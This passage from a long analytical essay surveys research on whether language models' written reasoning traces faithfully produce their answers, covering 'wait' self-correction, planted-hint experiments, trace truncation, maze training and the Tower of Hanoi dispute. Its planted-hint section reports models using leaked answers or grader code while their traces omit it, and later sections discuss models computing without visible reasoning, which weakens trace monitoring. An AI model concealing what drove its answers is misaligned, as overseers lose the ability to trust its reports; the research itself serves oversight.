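For Qwen2.5-1.5B, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report that traces with a shift were right 2.57% of the time and traces without one 16.44% of the time. This makes changing course look disastrous. The separate figures, which also cover the other models and two well-known ones that the researchers did not train, are less uniform:

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
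|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 2.51% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 4.96% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

Qwen2.5-1.5B almost never solved a Rush Hour board, with or without a shift in its trace. It also shifted far more often on Rush Hour than on any other task, so Rush Hour attempts make up about 83% of its traces with a shift but only 41% of those without. Its accuracy with a shift is therefore as low as 2.57% mostly because it is so bad at Rush Hour. Excluding Rush Hour, its accuracy is 15.0% with a shift and 27.9% without. The gap in percentage points is about the same, but attempts with a shift now succeed about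 half as often as the others, instead of less than a sixth as often.

On crosswords, by contrast, the raw accuracy of traces that contain a shift was about twice that of traces without one. But this difference comes from only about 1,000 traces with a shift, on 130 clues, and it depends on the temperature. Traces with a shift were 28 points more accurate at temperature 0 and 4.5 points less accurate at 0.7. The crossword prompt also told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed, so at least some of these shifts came from following the prompt.

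### Hard problems and bad starts

In mathematics, traces with a shift did worse for every model. One reason could be that models change course more often on hard problems. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at an easy problem, which it gets right 90% of the time, and 1,000 at a hard one, which it gets right 10% of the time. It changes course in 10 of the easy attempts and 90 of the hard ones, and this doesn't affect the result. Of the 100 attempts with a shift, 18 will be right (9 easy and 9 hard). The other 1,900 attempts will be right 52% of the time, so changing course will look harmful even though it had no effect.

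d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro dealt with this by using a regression that compares attempts at the same problem. The estimated penalty in mathematics shrank a lot:

| Model | Raw difference in accuracy (points) | With the problem held fixed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −18.35 | −8.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −37.85 | −8.33 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | −17.56 | −5.29 |

So between half and four fifths of the apparent harm came from which problems the shifts occurred on. (For crosswords, the raw advantage of 10.5 points fell to 3.3, which is compatible with no effect.)

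The remaining 5 to 8 points don't show that changing course is harmful either. Even on a single problem, some attempts start worse than others, and there is more reason for a "wait" in those. To tell whether changing course hurt, we would need to know how those attempts would have ended without it, and comparing finished traces can't show that.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to large reasoning models. The mathematics prompt limited responses to 750 tokens, which leaves little room to start again, whereas R1-Zero could use tens of thousands. The researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 as a check and found the same pattern, but R1 got only about 54% of the problems right without a shift, while DeepSeek reports 97.3% on the same benchmark. This gap of over 40 points, probably due to the token limit, makes the test a poor guide to what the model does under normal conditions. The paper also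 gives R1's rate of shifts as no more than 0.25% in the main text but about 5% in the tables.

### Making the model reconsider

An experiment can avoid the problem of bad starts because the researcher decides when the model reconsiders. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had the models answer each problem a second time, with an added prompt: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. Other wordings of the prompt also raised accuracy, and the gains were largest where the model had been most uncertain on the first pass.

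This is the best evidence in the study that reconsidering can help, and it is in tension with the word "illusion" in the title. But reconsidering didn't help everywhere. Crossword scores rose by only 0.45 points, and in mathematics Qwen2.5-7B gained about 6 points while Llama 3.1-8B lost about 4. Some of the benefit may also come from having a second attempt with a new token allowance, which would help a model that had run out of tokens the first time.

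### Where "wait" comes from

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) revisited the claim that reinforcement learning produces this kind of language. It examined 18 models trained, like R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. In all 18 cases, the base model hardly ever wrote "wait". Training raised scores on the MATH-500 benchmark by a median of 42.9 points, but 17 of the 18 models still used the word less than once per 20,000 tokens. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other phrases, such as "hold on" and "let me check", did not replace it.

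The gain of 42.9 points probably overstates how much mathematics the models learned, because the format of the prompt can lower a base model's score. Kou and colleagues record a rise from 16.9% to 76.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Liu and colleagues had found that the same base model scored 69.0% when they gave it only the question. Still, the models clearly improved on the benchmark without generating the word "wait".

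The word "wait" seems to come from training data. The developers of OLMo-3 released copies of the model from every stage of its training, so Kou and colleagues could see when the word appeared. Its rate was about 0.04 per 1,000 tokens during the initial training on general text and rose to 4.03 in the next stage, when the developers added reasoning traces to the data. Similarly, 13 of 14 models built from base models that lacked the word began using it after developers trained them on reasoning traces.

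Reinforcement learning can then make an existing habit more frequent. In OLMo-3, it raised its rate from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens. Depending on the details of the training, it can also eliminate the habit. Kou and colleagues taught a small model to write "wait" by training it on 512 traces full of the word, then applied their own version of reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the word did not appear once in three million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

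The simplest explanation for R1-Zero is that its base model had learned to write "wait" from reasoning traces on the web, and reinforcement learning made it do so more often. This fits what Liu and colleagues saw in DeepSeek-V3-Base. The explanation isn't certain, because the largest model in these experiments has 32 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion. The eighteenth model is another reason for doubt. It started from Qwen3-4B-Base and did begin to write "wait" during reinforcement learning, 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues suspect that its base model had seen reasoning traces too, but they can't confirm it.

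Even so, "wait" can be a response to a real error. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 the first few steps of a solution, sometimes with an arithmetic error planted in them, and checked whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning, the share of openings with an error that led to a "wait" rose from 47.1% to 73.7%, while false alarms on openings without one rose from 19.9% to 25.4%. The model had been 2.4 times as likely to write "wait" when there was an error, and was 2.9 times as likely after the training.

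This also helps explain the lower accuracy that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found. If models tend to write "wait" after making an error, traces with a "wait" will contain more errors, and will probably end in a wrong answer more often even if writing "wait" sometimes leads to a correction.

### A judge that reversed the trend

Counting a word is easy, but deciding whether a model has really revised its reasoning takes judgement, and researchers often leave that to another language model. Kou and colleagues tested this on 60 sentences from OLMo-3, some from before reinforcement learning and some from after. A panel of ten annotators with doctoral-level training agreed on labels without knowing which version had written each sentence. Two language models then labelled the same sentences. The estimated shares of sentences that revise an earlier step were:

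| Who labelled the sentences | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| First LLM judge | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Second LLM judge | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The human panel found that revision became much more common, but a researcher relying on the first judge would have reported that it had halved, because that judge marked revisions in the earlier model's text that the panel did not. Its overall agreement with the panel was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The second judge scored only slightly better, at 0.71, but got the trend right. With just 60 sentences, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the example shows that a judge with decent average agreement can still get a comparison wrong if its errors are concentrated on one side.

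The same problem could affect the million traces, since GPT-4o decided which ones contained a shift. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared its labels with human labels on only 20 traces. GPT-4o matched the human majority on 90% of them, but pairs of annotators agreed only 70% of the time on average, so even people found the concept hard to apply. The labelling method also changed the size of the result. In one comparison on mathematics, traces that GPT-4o labelled as containing a shift were 13.9 points less accurate than the rest, while the difference for traces containing a cue word was 4.0 points.

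### What the excerpt established

The excerpt proves that a model trained only on final answers can write like someone having second thoughts. It doesn't prove that R1-Zero ever corrected a mistake, because it doesn't include a correction. It also isn't evidence that reinforcement learning created the behaviour, since the base model wrote similar things. The evidence for R1-Zero's ability is its rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, which would be equally strong evidence if the model had never written "wait".

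It is still unclear whether reflection contributed to that rise. R1-Zero's reflective responses were not reliably more accurate than the others, but one would expect the same if the model reflected mainly on problems it was likely to get wrong and reflection helped a little. A direct test would be to stop R1-Zero just before it writes "wait", make it continue without the word in half of the cases, and compare the accuracy of the answers.

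## Does the written reasoning produce the answer? Experiments with planted hints and altered traces

To test whether the written reasoning produces the answer, researchers change something in the prompt or the trace and see whether the answer changes too. For example, they could remove the word "wait" from R1-Zero's traces and compare the answers. Reading a trace isn't enough, because the answer may be largely determined before the model writes anything. If option C is already the likely answer once the model has processed the question, and the model then writes three paragraphs in favour of C, the text can look just like an argument that led there.

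Faithfulness is the degree to which a written trace reflects the process that produced the answer. It is separate from correctness, because a trace may contain a valid proof that had no influence on the answer, or accurately record the mistake that led to a wrong answer.

Psychologists found this problem in people first. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but none gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when asked. In 1980 K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that verbal reports can be good data when people say aloud what they are attending to during a task, and are less reliable when people explain themselves afterwards. A reasoning trace resembles thinking aloud, but Ericsson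 and Simon's argument rests on a theory of human short-term memory, so it doesn't automatically apply to language models.

### Planted hints

The commonest test of faithfulness goes back to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, and their written reasoning didn't mention it. The design now usually works like this:

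1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, say C.
3. Keep the case only if the answer switches to C.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges that the hint played a part.

The result is a rate:

acknowledgement rate = (switches where the trace acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option)

In May 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with planted hints in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint, including an authority's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and a glimpse of the grader's code. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), which builds on their work, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned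 it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more, the rate of acknowledgment stayed below 2%.

Some switches to the hinted answer will be accidental. Suppose a hint causes 80 switches, and another 20 happen because the model was unsure and any change to the prompt could have changed its answer. A perfectly faithful model would then score only 80%, since the hint didn't cause the other 20 switches. But accidental switches could explain a rate of 25% only if they made up three quarters of the total.

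Someone using traces to judge a benchmark score needs to know whether the model used leaked answers. Suppose a model acknowledges using a leaked answer 25% of the time, and a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that it used one on a particular question. A trace that doesn't mention the leak lowers that chance only to 43% (0.75/1.75). Reading more traces helps if the omissions are independent. If the model used leaked answers on all of 20 questions, the chance that none of the traces would mention them is 0.75^20, or 0.3%. At an acknowledgement rate of 2%, that chance rises to 0.98^20, or 67%, so 20 traces with no mention of a leak would be very weak evidence that the model hadn't used leaked answers.

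How often a model acknowledges a hint depends a lot on the model. Young put 498 questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. Across all the models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to someone's opinion and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency.

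These percentages depend on how the traces are classified. Young compared three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For the hints based on someone's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, barely better than chance. It is hard to decide what should count as acknowledging a hint, because a trace can include "the professor suggests C, but let me check" and then an argument for C, without any statement that the hint affected the answer.

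Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgements. A more mundane explanation is that final answers leave out most of what is in a trace. Either way, someone who sees only the answer will miss most of the acknowledgements.

Whether a hint helps or harms may also affect how often a model acknowledges it. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. This pattern makes inflated scores harder to detect, because helpful hints are the ones that inflate them.

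*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), however, found that reasoning models mention planted cues significantly more often than ordinary language models do, so the extra training may have made their traces more faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might draw a model's attention to option C, after which the model finds a good argument for C and relies on it. The trace would then omit one cause of the answer but correctly report another. Planted-hint experiments can detect the omission but can't show whether the written argument helped produce the answer.

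### Cutting a trace short

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut traces short and added mistakes to them. If the answer stayed the same, they treated the reasoning as post hoc, or written to fit an answer already chosen. By this measure, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questioned whether the test measured faithfulness. A model that can name the capital of France without reasoning will answer "Paris" whatever happens to its trace, so better models will look less faithful simply because they can answer more questions this way. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reported that larger models follow their written steps more.

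Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of the text more finely. They let a model write its full trace, cut the trace at every tenth of its length, and fed each partial trace back to the model with a marker that closed the scratchpad. The model then had to answer with a single letter, and they recorded the probability of each option. They tested five open models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters, on two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro (about 12,000 questions on many subjects).

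With no trace, the models got between 30.8% and 42.3% of the GPQA questions right, where guessing would give 25%. With their full traces, they got between 49.0% and 73.1%. A minority of answers changed from right to wrong, including between 7% and 11% of all GPQA answers.

Any extra text might have produced the gain, so Ballon and colleagues also filled the scratchpad with three kinds of substitute text of the same length. The ranges below cover all five models and both benchmarks.

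| Text in the scratchpad | Change in accuracy compared with an empty scratchpad (points) |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same trace with its tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace from a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

For these models and questions, the content of the trace matters a great deal. Its order matters too, since shuffling removed most of the benefit. This is good evidence that the traces contribute to the answers.

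This result is weaker evidence that the steps work in the way they seem to. The conclusion tends to appear near the end of a trace, and the steepest gains came in the last 40% of the text, so part of those gains may reflect a model copying an answer it had already written. The experiment also found a case where formatting influenced the answer. About 27% of the traces by one model, Qwen3-8B, contained a command that draws a box around an answer. This made the model more likely to choose option A, and its accuracy fell when it received the last tenth of its own reasoning. Ballon and colleagues say that they did not test whether traces are faithful to the models' internal computation.

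They also took partial traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave them to a second, usually stronger, model. When the second model had to answer immediately after seeing 80% of a bad trace on a GPQA question, it was right 16.4% to 24.6% of the time, depending on the pair of models, and it repeated the same wrong answer 50.2% to 66.1% of the time. When it could continue reasoning first, it was right 25.5% to 50.3% of the time. Bad reasoning therefore affects answers, just as good reasoning does, and further reasoning can undo some of the damage.

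### Training on traces from the wrong maze

Ballon and colleagues altered the traces of models that had already finished training, whereas Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, altered the traces that models learned from. Some of the same researchers had complained in *Position* (2025) that people assume the correctness of a trace is closely linked to the correctness of the solution. This link is hard to check in ordinary English, where it is often unclear what counts as a valid step, so *Beyond Semantics* uses a task in which a program can check every line.

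The task is to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. A standard search algorithm called A* does this by repeatedly exploring the cell with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of steps from the start to cell n, and h(n) is the number of steps from n to the goal, ignoring walls. If a cell is 3 steps from the start, and the goal is 4 columns across and 2 rows down from that cell, then f = 3 + 6 = 9. The algorithm can print a line whenever it adds a cell to its list or finishes with a cell, and these lines make up a trace.

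Valmeekam and colleagues trained small models (half a billion parameters) from scratch on mazes, traces and solutions. Models trained on correct traces solved many more mazes than models trained on solutions alone, but they often produced a correct path after a trace that broke the rules of the A* search algorithm. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct paths, raised the number of mazes solved but did not make the traces more valid, and in some cases made them less valid.

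The researchers then swapped traces between mazes, so that each trace described a search through a different maze, and trained models on them. These models did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and better on mazes of a different type from the ones in training. The text they produced didn't describe the maze they were solving, so any benefit from producing it can't have come from a search through that maze.

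Ballon and colleagues found that a trace from the wrong question was useless or harmful because their models had learned to use text relevant to the question. The maze models never had such text and learned to solve mazes without it, so the two findings are compatible. Together the experiments suggest that intermediate text can help without meaning anything, but that in large language models most of the benefit comes from relevant content. The maze study shows only what is possible with small models and one kind of puzzle, so I would not use it to dismiss a page of sensible algebra from a much larger model.

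### Problems too hard to answer at once

Another defence of traces is that when a problem needs more consecutive steps than a model can perform in producing one token, some of the work has to pass through the text. To produce a token, a model of the usual design passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform one after another. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result when it produces the next token. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes current reasoning models as making extensive use of the trace for serial computation.

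DeepSeek-R1's collapse on AIME 2024 when it had to answer immediately fits this argument well. The model plainly needed to write something, but the argument doesn't establish that every line mattered or that the words mean to the model what they mean to a human reader. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly argues that reasoning tokens are an important part of the process that leads to the answer but not a faithful explanation of it.

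The argument also applies only to problems that the model can't solve without writing out its reasoning, and by late 2026 there were far fewer of these. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked this change in frontier models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from the UK AI Security Institute. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the figures for mathematics. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The models that the institute had tested before could only solve problems that would take up to about 6 minutes.

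*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a similar range from a separate test on 37 benchmarks without a chain of thought (CoT). The prompt told Astra to give its final answer as the first token, and the records show no hidden reasoning tokens. The researchers guess that Astra fails half the time on tasks that take a human 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

That guess leans heavily on an assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks and assumed that Astra would score zero on them. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, this brought the estimate down from 150 minutes to 19. The scores themselves are more solid:

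| Benchmark, answered without a trace | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64% | 89% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Astra had a different prompt from GPT-5.5, which may account for some of the difference, though hardly for a rise from 1% to 55%.

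Young and Ballon also used GPQA Diamond. Ballon's models got at most 42.3% of it right without a trace, so a trace could improve their scores a lot. But if Astra writes a page of reasoning before answering a GPQA question, it would very likely have given the right answer without that reasoning. The argument that a model needs its trace still has some force on sudoku and KenKen, where a solver has to keep track of many intermediate results.

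Another result in the same write-up bears on the maze study. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt as filler, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 12.4 points. The numbers contained no information about the problems, so they probably helped by giving the model more positions at which to compute before it had to answer. On a set of 106 questions about strategy, however, adding just ten numbers lowered accuracy by about 14 points. The gain in mathematics is still direct evidence that a leading model can do useful work alongside text that reveals nothing about that work.

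OpenAI's own researchers expect models to need written reasoning less as they improve. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, link the ability to reason without a trace to the base model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always hesitates between ten equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity is a basic aim of the first stage of training, and Wang and colleagues found that it brings better reasoning without a trace. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the same correlation.

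Some changes to a model's architecture have a similar effect, according to Wang and colleagues. Astra is reportedly a "looped" transformer, as draganover notes. This type of model passes its input through the same layers several times, so it can perform more steps in sequence before it writes anything.

### Derivations and self-descriptions

A valid derivation in a trace, like the 3-SAT proofs, supports an existence claim regardless of how the model produced it. The planted-hint results don't weaken this support, even if the model reached the answer before it wrote the derivation.

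Traces also contain statements about the model's own conduct, such as "I checked this in a dictionary" or "I am ignoring the suggested answer". The text may not record the events these statements describe, and the acknowledgement rates give good reason not to take the statements on trust. Researchers can check some of them against agent logs and test others by experiment. If a trace contains a claim that the suggested answer had no influence, a researcher can delete the suggestion and run the question several more times. If it contains a claim that the model solved a problem by symmetry, a researcher can alter the problem so that the symmetry fails and see whether the answer changes as it should.

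An invalid step in a trace is weak evidence that a model can't do the task, since the maze models reached correct paths through invalid traces. When the answer is wrong, the invalid step may not even be the reason. To test whether it was, a researcher can correct the step and have the model continue from there many times, then do the same with the step left uncorrected. If the model reaches the right answer much more often after the correction, the mistake contributed to the wrong answer.

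## The Tower of Hanoi dispute: a collapsing score and what the outputs said

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once a problem gets complicated enough. They gave several models puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy fell to zero. They suggested that current models "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Critics replied that the test mostly measured whether models would write out very long lists. A model might get a list of 1,023 moves wrong because it can't reason, or because it made a single slip.

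### The puzzles and the collapse

In the Tower of Hanoi, N disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, may never put a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to get the whole stack to the third peg. This takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. There were three other puzzles:

- Checker Jumping: N red and N blue checkers swap sides along a line with one free space, in (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
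- River Crossing: N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time.

Shojaee and colleagues could change the size of these puzzles without changing the rules, and a program could check every move. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, whose traces they could read, and compared them with counterparts that answer without a trace. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini but scored only its answers. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, without tools, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens. An attempt failed if it included any illegal move.

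On small puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones the reasoning models were ahead, and on large ones everything failed. In the Tower of Hanoi the trouble started at seven or eight disks. R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts and practically none with nine. (18.2% isn't a possible share of 25 attempts. The researchers discarded responses in the wrong format, and 4 successes out of 22 would fit.)

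The models' reasoning grew longer as the puzzle got bigger, then shortened near the point of collapse, even though the models mostly had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took the drop as a sign of a fundamental limit.

### What the simulator found in the traces

The researchers also checked Claude's reasoning traces. Software extracted every list of moves, noted how far through the trace it appeared, and ran it through a simulator that recorded the first illegal move. With up to four disks, Claude often found the solution early and then wrote wrong ones. With five to seven, correct lists tended to come later. With eight or more, the traces contained almost no correct lists.

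The pattern on easy puzzles may be partly an artefact of how the software counted solutions. When the same list of moves appeared several times, the software kept only the first. In one trace printed in the paper, Claude solves the two-disk puzzle at once and then repeats its three-move solution six times. The software would record one success near the start, but it would count each new wrong list separately.

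The prompt for that puzzle also seems to have been faulty. In its trace, Claude keeps returning to a description of the goal that leaves out disk 2, and suggests the description contains a typo. Some of this apparent overthinking was therefore a sensible response to a garbled prompt.

A second printed trace, from River Crossing with two pairs, is more damaging to the model. Claude rejects several legal positions as violations, then accepts an illegal crossing that leaves actor 1 with agent 2 while agent 1 is on the other bank. It writes "Perfect!" and submits the wrong answer, although the prompt had included a valid solution to this exact puzzle as an example of the required format. The puzzle takes only five crossings, so the length of the move list can't explain the failure. This is one selected trace, so it doesn't establish how often Claude did this.

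Claude's first error came after move 100 with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12. The shortest 12-disk solution begins by moving the ten smallest disks to the third peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the same as the 10-disk solution. A program that followed the standard algorithm would do equally well on both. Claude made the same moves less reliably with two more disks underneath, which is good evidence that it wasn't following the algorithm consistently.

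### "I'll stop here"

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Claude Opus largely wrote. Its main objections are that models deliberately cut long lists short, that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution, and that models do well at the Tower of Hanoi if they can answer with a program.

Lawsen later said that he had intended the comment as a joke, calling it "obvious satire" in an explanation quoted in a thread by Kellogg (2025). Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, used this to dismiss the comment, which did contain mathematical errors. But each of its three objections still needs checking, because an objection made in a joke can be valid.

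As evidence for the first point, Lawsen quotes an output that breaks off with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". The output came from a replication that a Twitter user had posted, not from Apple's experiment, and Lawsen doesn't report how many outputs contained anything similar. This hand-picked example shows only that a model sometimes abbreviates its answer.

thezvi's *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)* quotes more of the replication, which reported that models began refusing to write out all the moves at around 9 to 11 disks. The blogger Sean Goedecke also ran tests, and Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* quotes his conclusion that models "decide early on that hundreds of algorithmic steps are too many". Deliberate stopping is therefore a plausible reason for some of the shorter, incomplete lists of moves, but it can't explain illegal moves.

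*BeyondBench* (2025) includes a seven-disk attempt by Qwen3-4B, a small model without extended reasoning. The first 22 moves are legal, but move 23 puts a large disk on a smaller one, and more invalid moves follow. At move 63 the output states that all the disks have arrived, although the puzzle needs at least 127 moves. The minimum for six disks is 63.

Several critics blamed the token limit instead. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit. But an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550, or 4% of the limit. Lawsen concedes in a revised comment that the collapse came well before the limit, and Apple dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks from its revised paper. Even 12 disks may be too many, because the prompt required the complete list of moves in both the reasoning and the answer, and two 12-disk lists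 would need about 82,000 tokens. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models also wrote whole Tower of Hanoi solutions, and none of their outputs ran into a limit.

### Small errors over a thousand moves

A better explanation for much of the collapse is that longer solutions give a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each move right with probability p and its errors are independent, its chance of writing a perfect list of M moves is p^M. This is the same formula as pass^k, with moves in place of attempts. Ten disks need 1,023 moves, so a model that is 99.9% accurate on each move will write a perfect list only about 36% of the time (0.999^1023).

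| Disks | Moves | Perfect lists at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 3.8% |

If a model is equally accurate on every move, each extra disk roughly squares its chance of success, because the number of moves roughly doubles. Such a model that completes half of its seven-disk lists should complete about 25% with eight disks, 6% with nine and 0.4% with ten. R1's 18.2% with eight disks and near-zero score with nine are close to this. A graph of such results looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model's accuracy on each move stays the same.

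Apple's revised paper reports that failures come early, typically around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. This is a good reply to the argument about token limits, but some risk of error on each move would also produce early failures. At the error rate that produces 50% success with seven disks, though, the failed eight-disk lists should first go wrong around move 100 on average. So the models seem to have become less accurate per move as the puzzles grew, as Claude did between 10 and 12 disks.

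In the replication that thezvi quotes, above about seven disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated the algorithm and then wrote out its answer without reasoning about individual moves. This may be one reason its traces got shorter and its errors more frequent at about the same number of disks, but it doesn't explain why it did worse with 12 disks than with 10.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the simple formula fits poorly, because errors within a response are related. In their account, small inaccuracies in the model's attention (the mechanism that picks out relevant earlier tokens) build up over a long task until they produce a wrong token. They express accuracy a in terms of the length of the task c:

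a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of different ways to go wrong, and Γ and γ are the gamma function and its incomplete version. When q = 2, this simplifies to

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

Suppose a model gets half of its 100-move lists right. This formula predicts that it will get 94% of 50-move lists and 16% of 200-move lists right, while a constant error rate predicts 71% and 25%. Under the formula, accuracy stays high for longer and then drops faster, so the decline looks even more like a sudden collapse.

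The formula fitted most of the results from eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The good fits are only moderate evidence for the proposed mechanism, because a curve with two adjustable parameters can match many kinds of decline.

Apple tried to rule out one source of accumulating errors by running R1 at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next token. R1's score still collapsed, slightly earlier than before. But the most likely token can still be wrong. A model at temperature zero also gives nearly the same response every time, so the test amounts to about one attempt at each puzzle. If R1 normally solves the eight-disk puzzle 18% of the time, a single attempt will usually fail.

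### Knowing the algorithm and carrying it out

Lawsen's 15-disk test asked for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution. He reports "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, in under 5,000 tokens, but admits that he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The test is also easier than it sounds, because the same short program works for any number of disks. That program is a textbook example that the models had almost certainly seen in training.

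The Decoder reports a more careful version of this argument from Lawrence Chan of the evaluation group METR. Chan thinks a model that can't list more than 32,000 moves, but can write a program that does, has a functional understanding of the task. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test reasoning, and that a program the model has memorised is no evidence of reasoning. Both points seem fair, since the program shows that the model can produce the algorithm but not whether it can carry out the steps itself.

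In a separate test, Apple put the algorithm in the prompt, and scores still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Sceptics found this the most telling result in the paper. Colin Fraser, whom thezvi quotes, said, "They tell it to do the steps. It doesn't do the steps." Goedecke reads the results as showing that some models could handle one more disk when given the algorithm.

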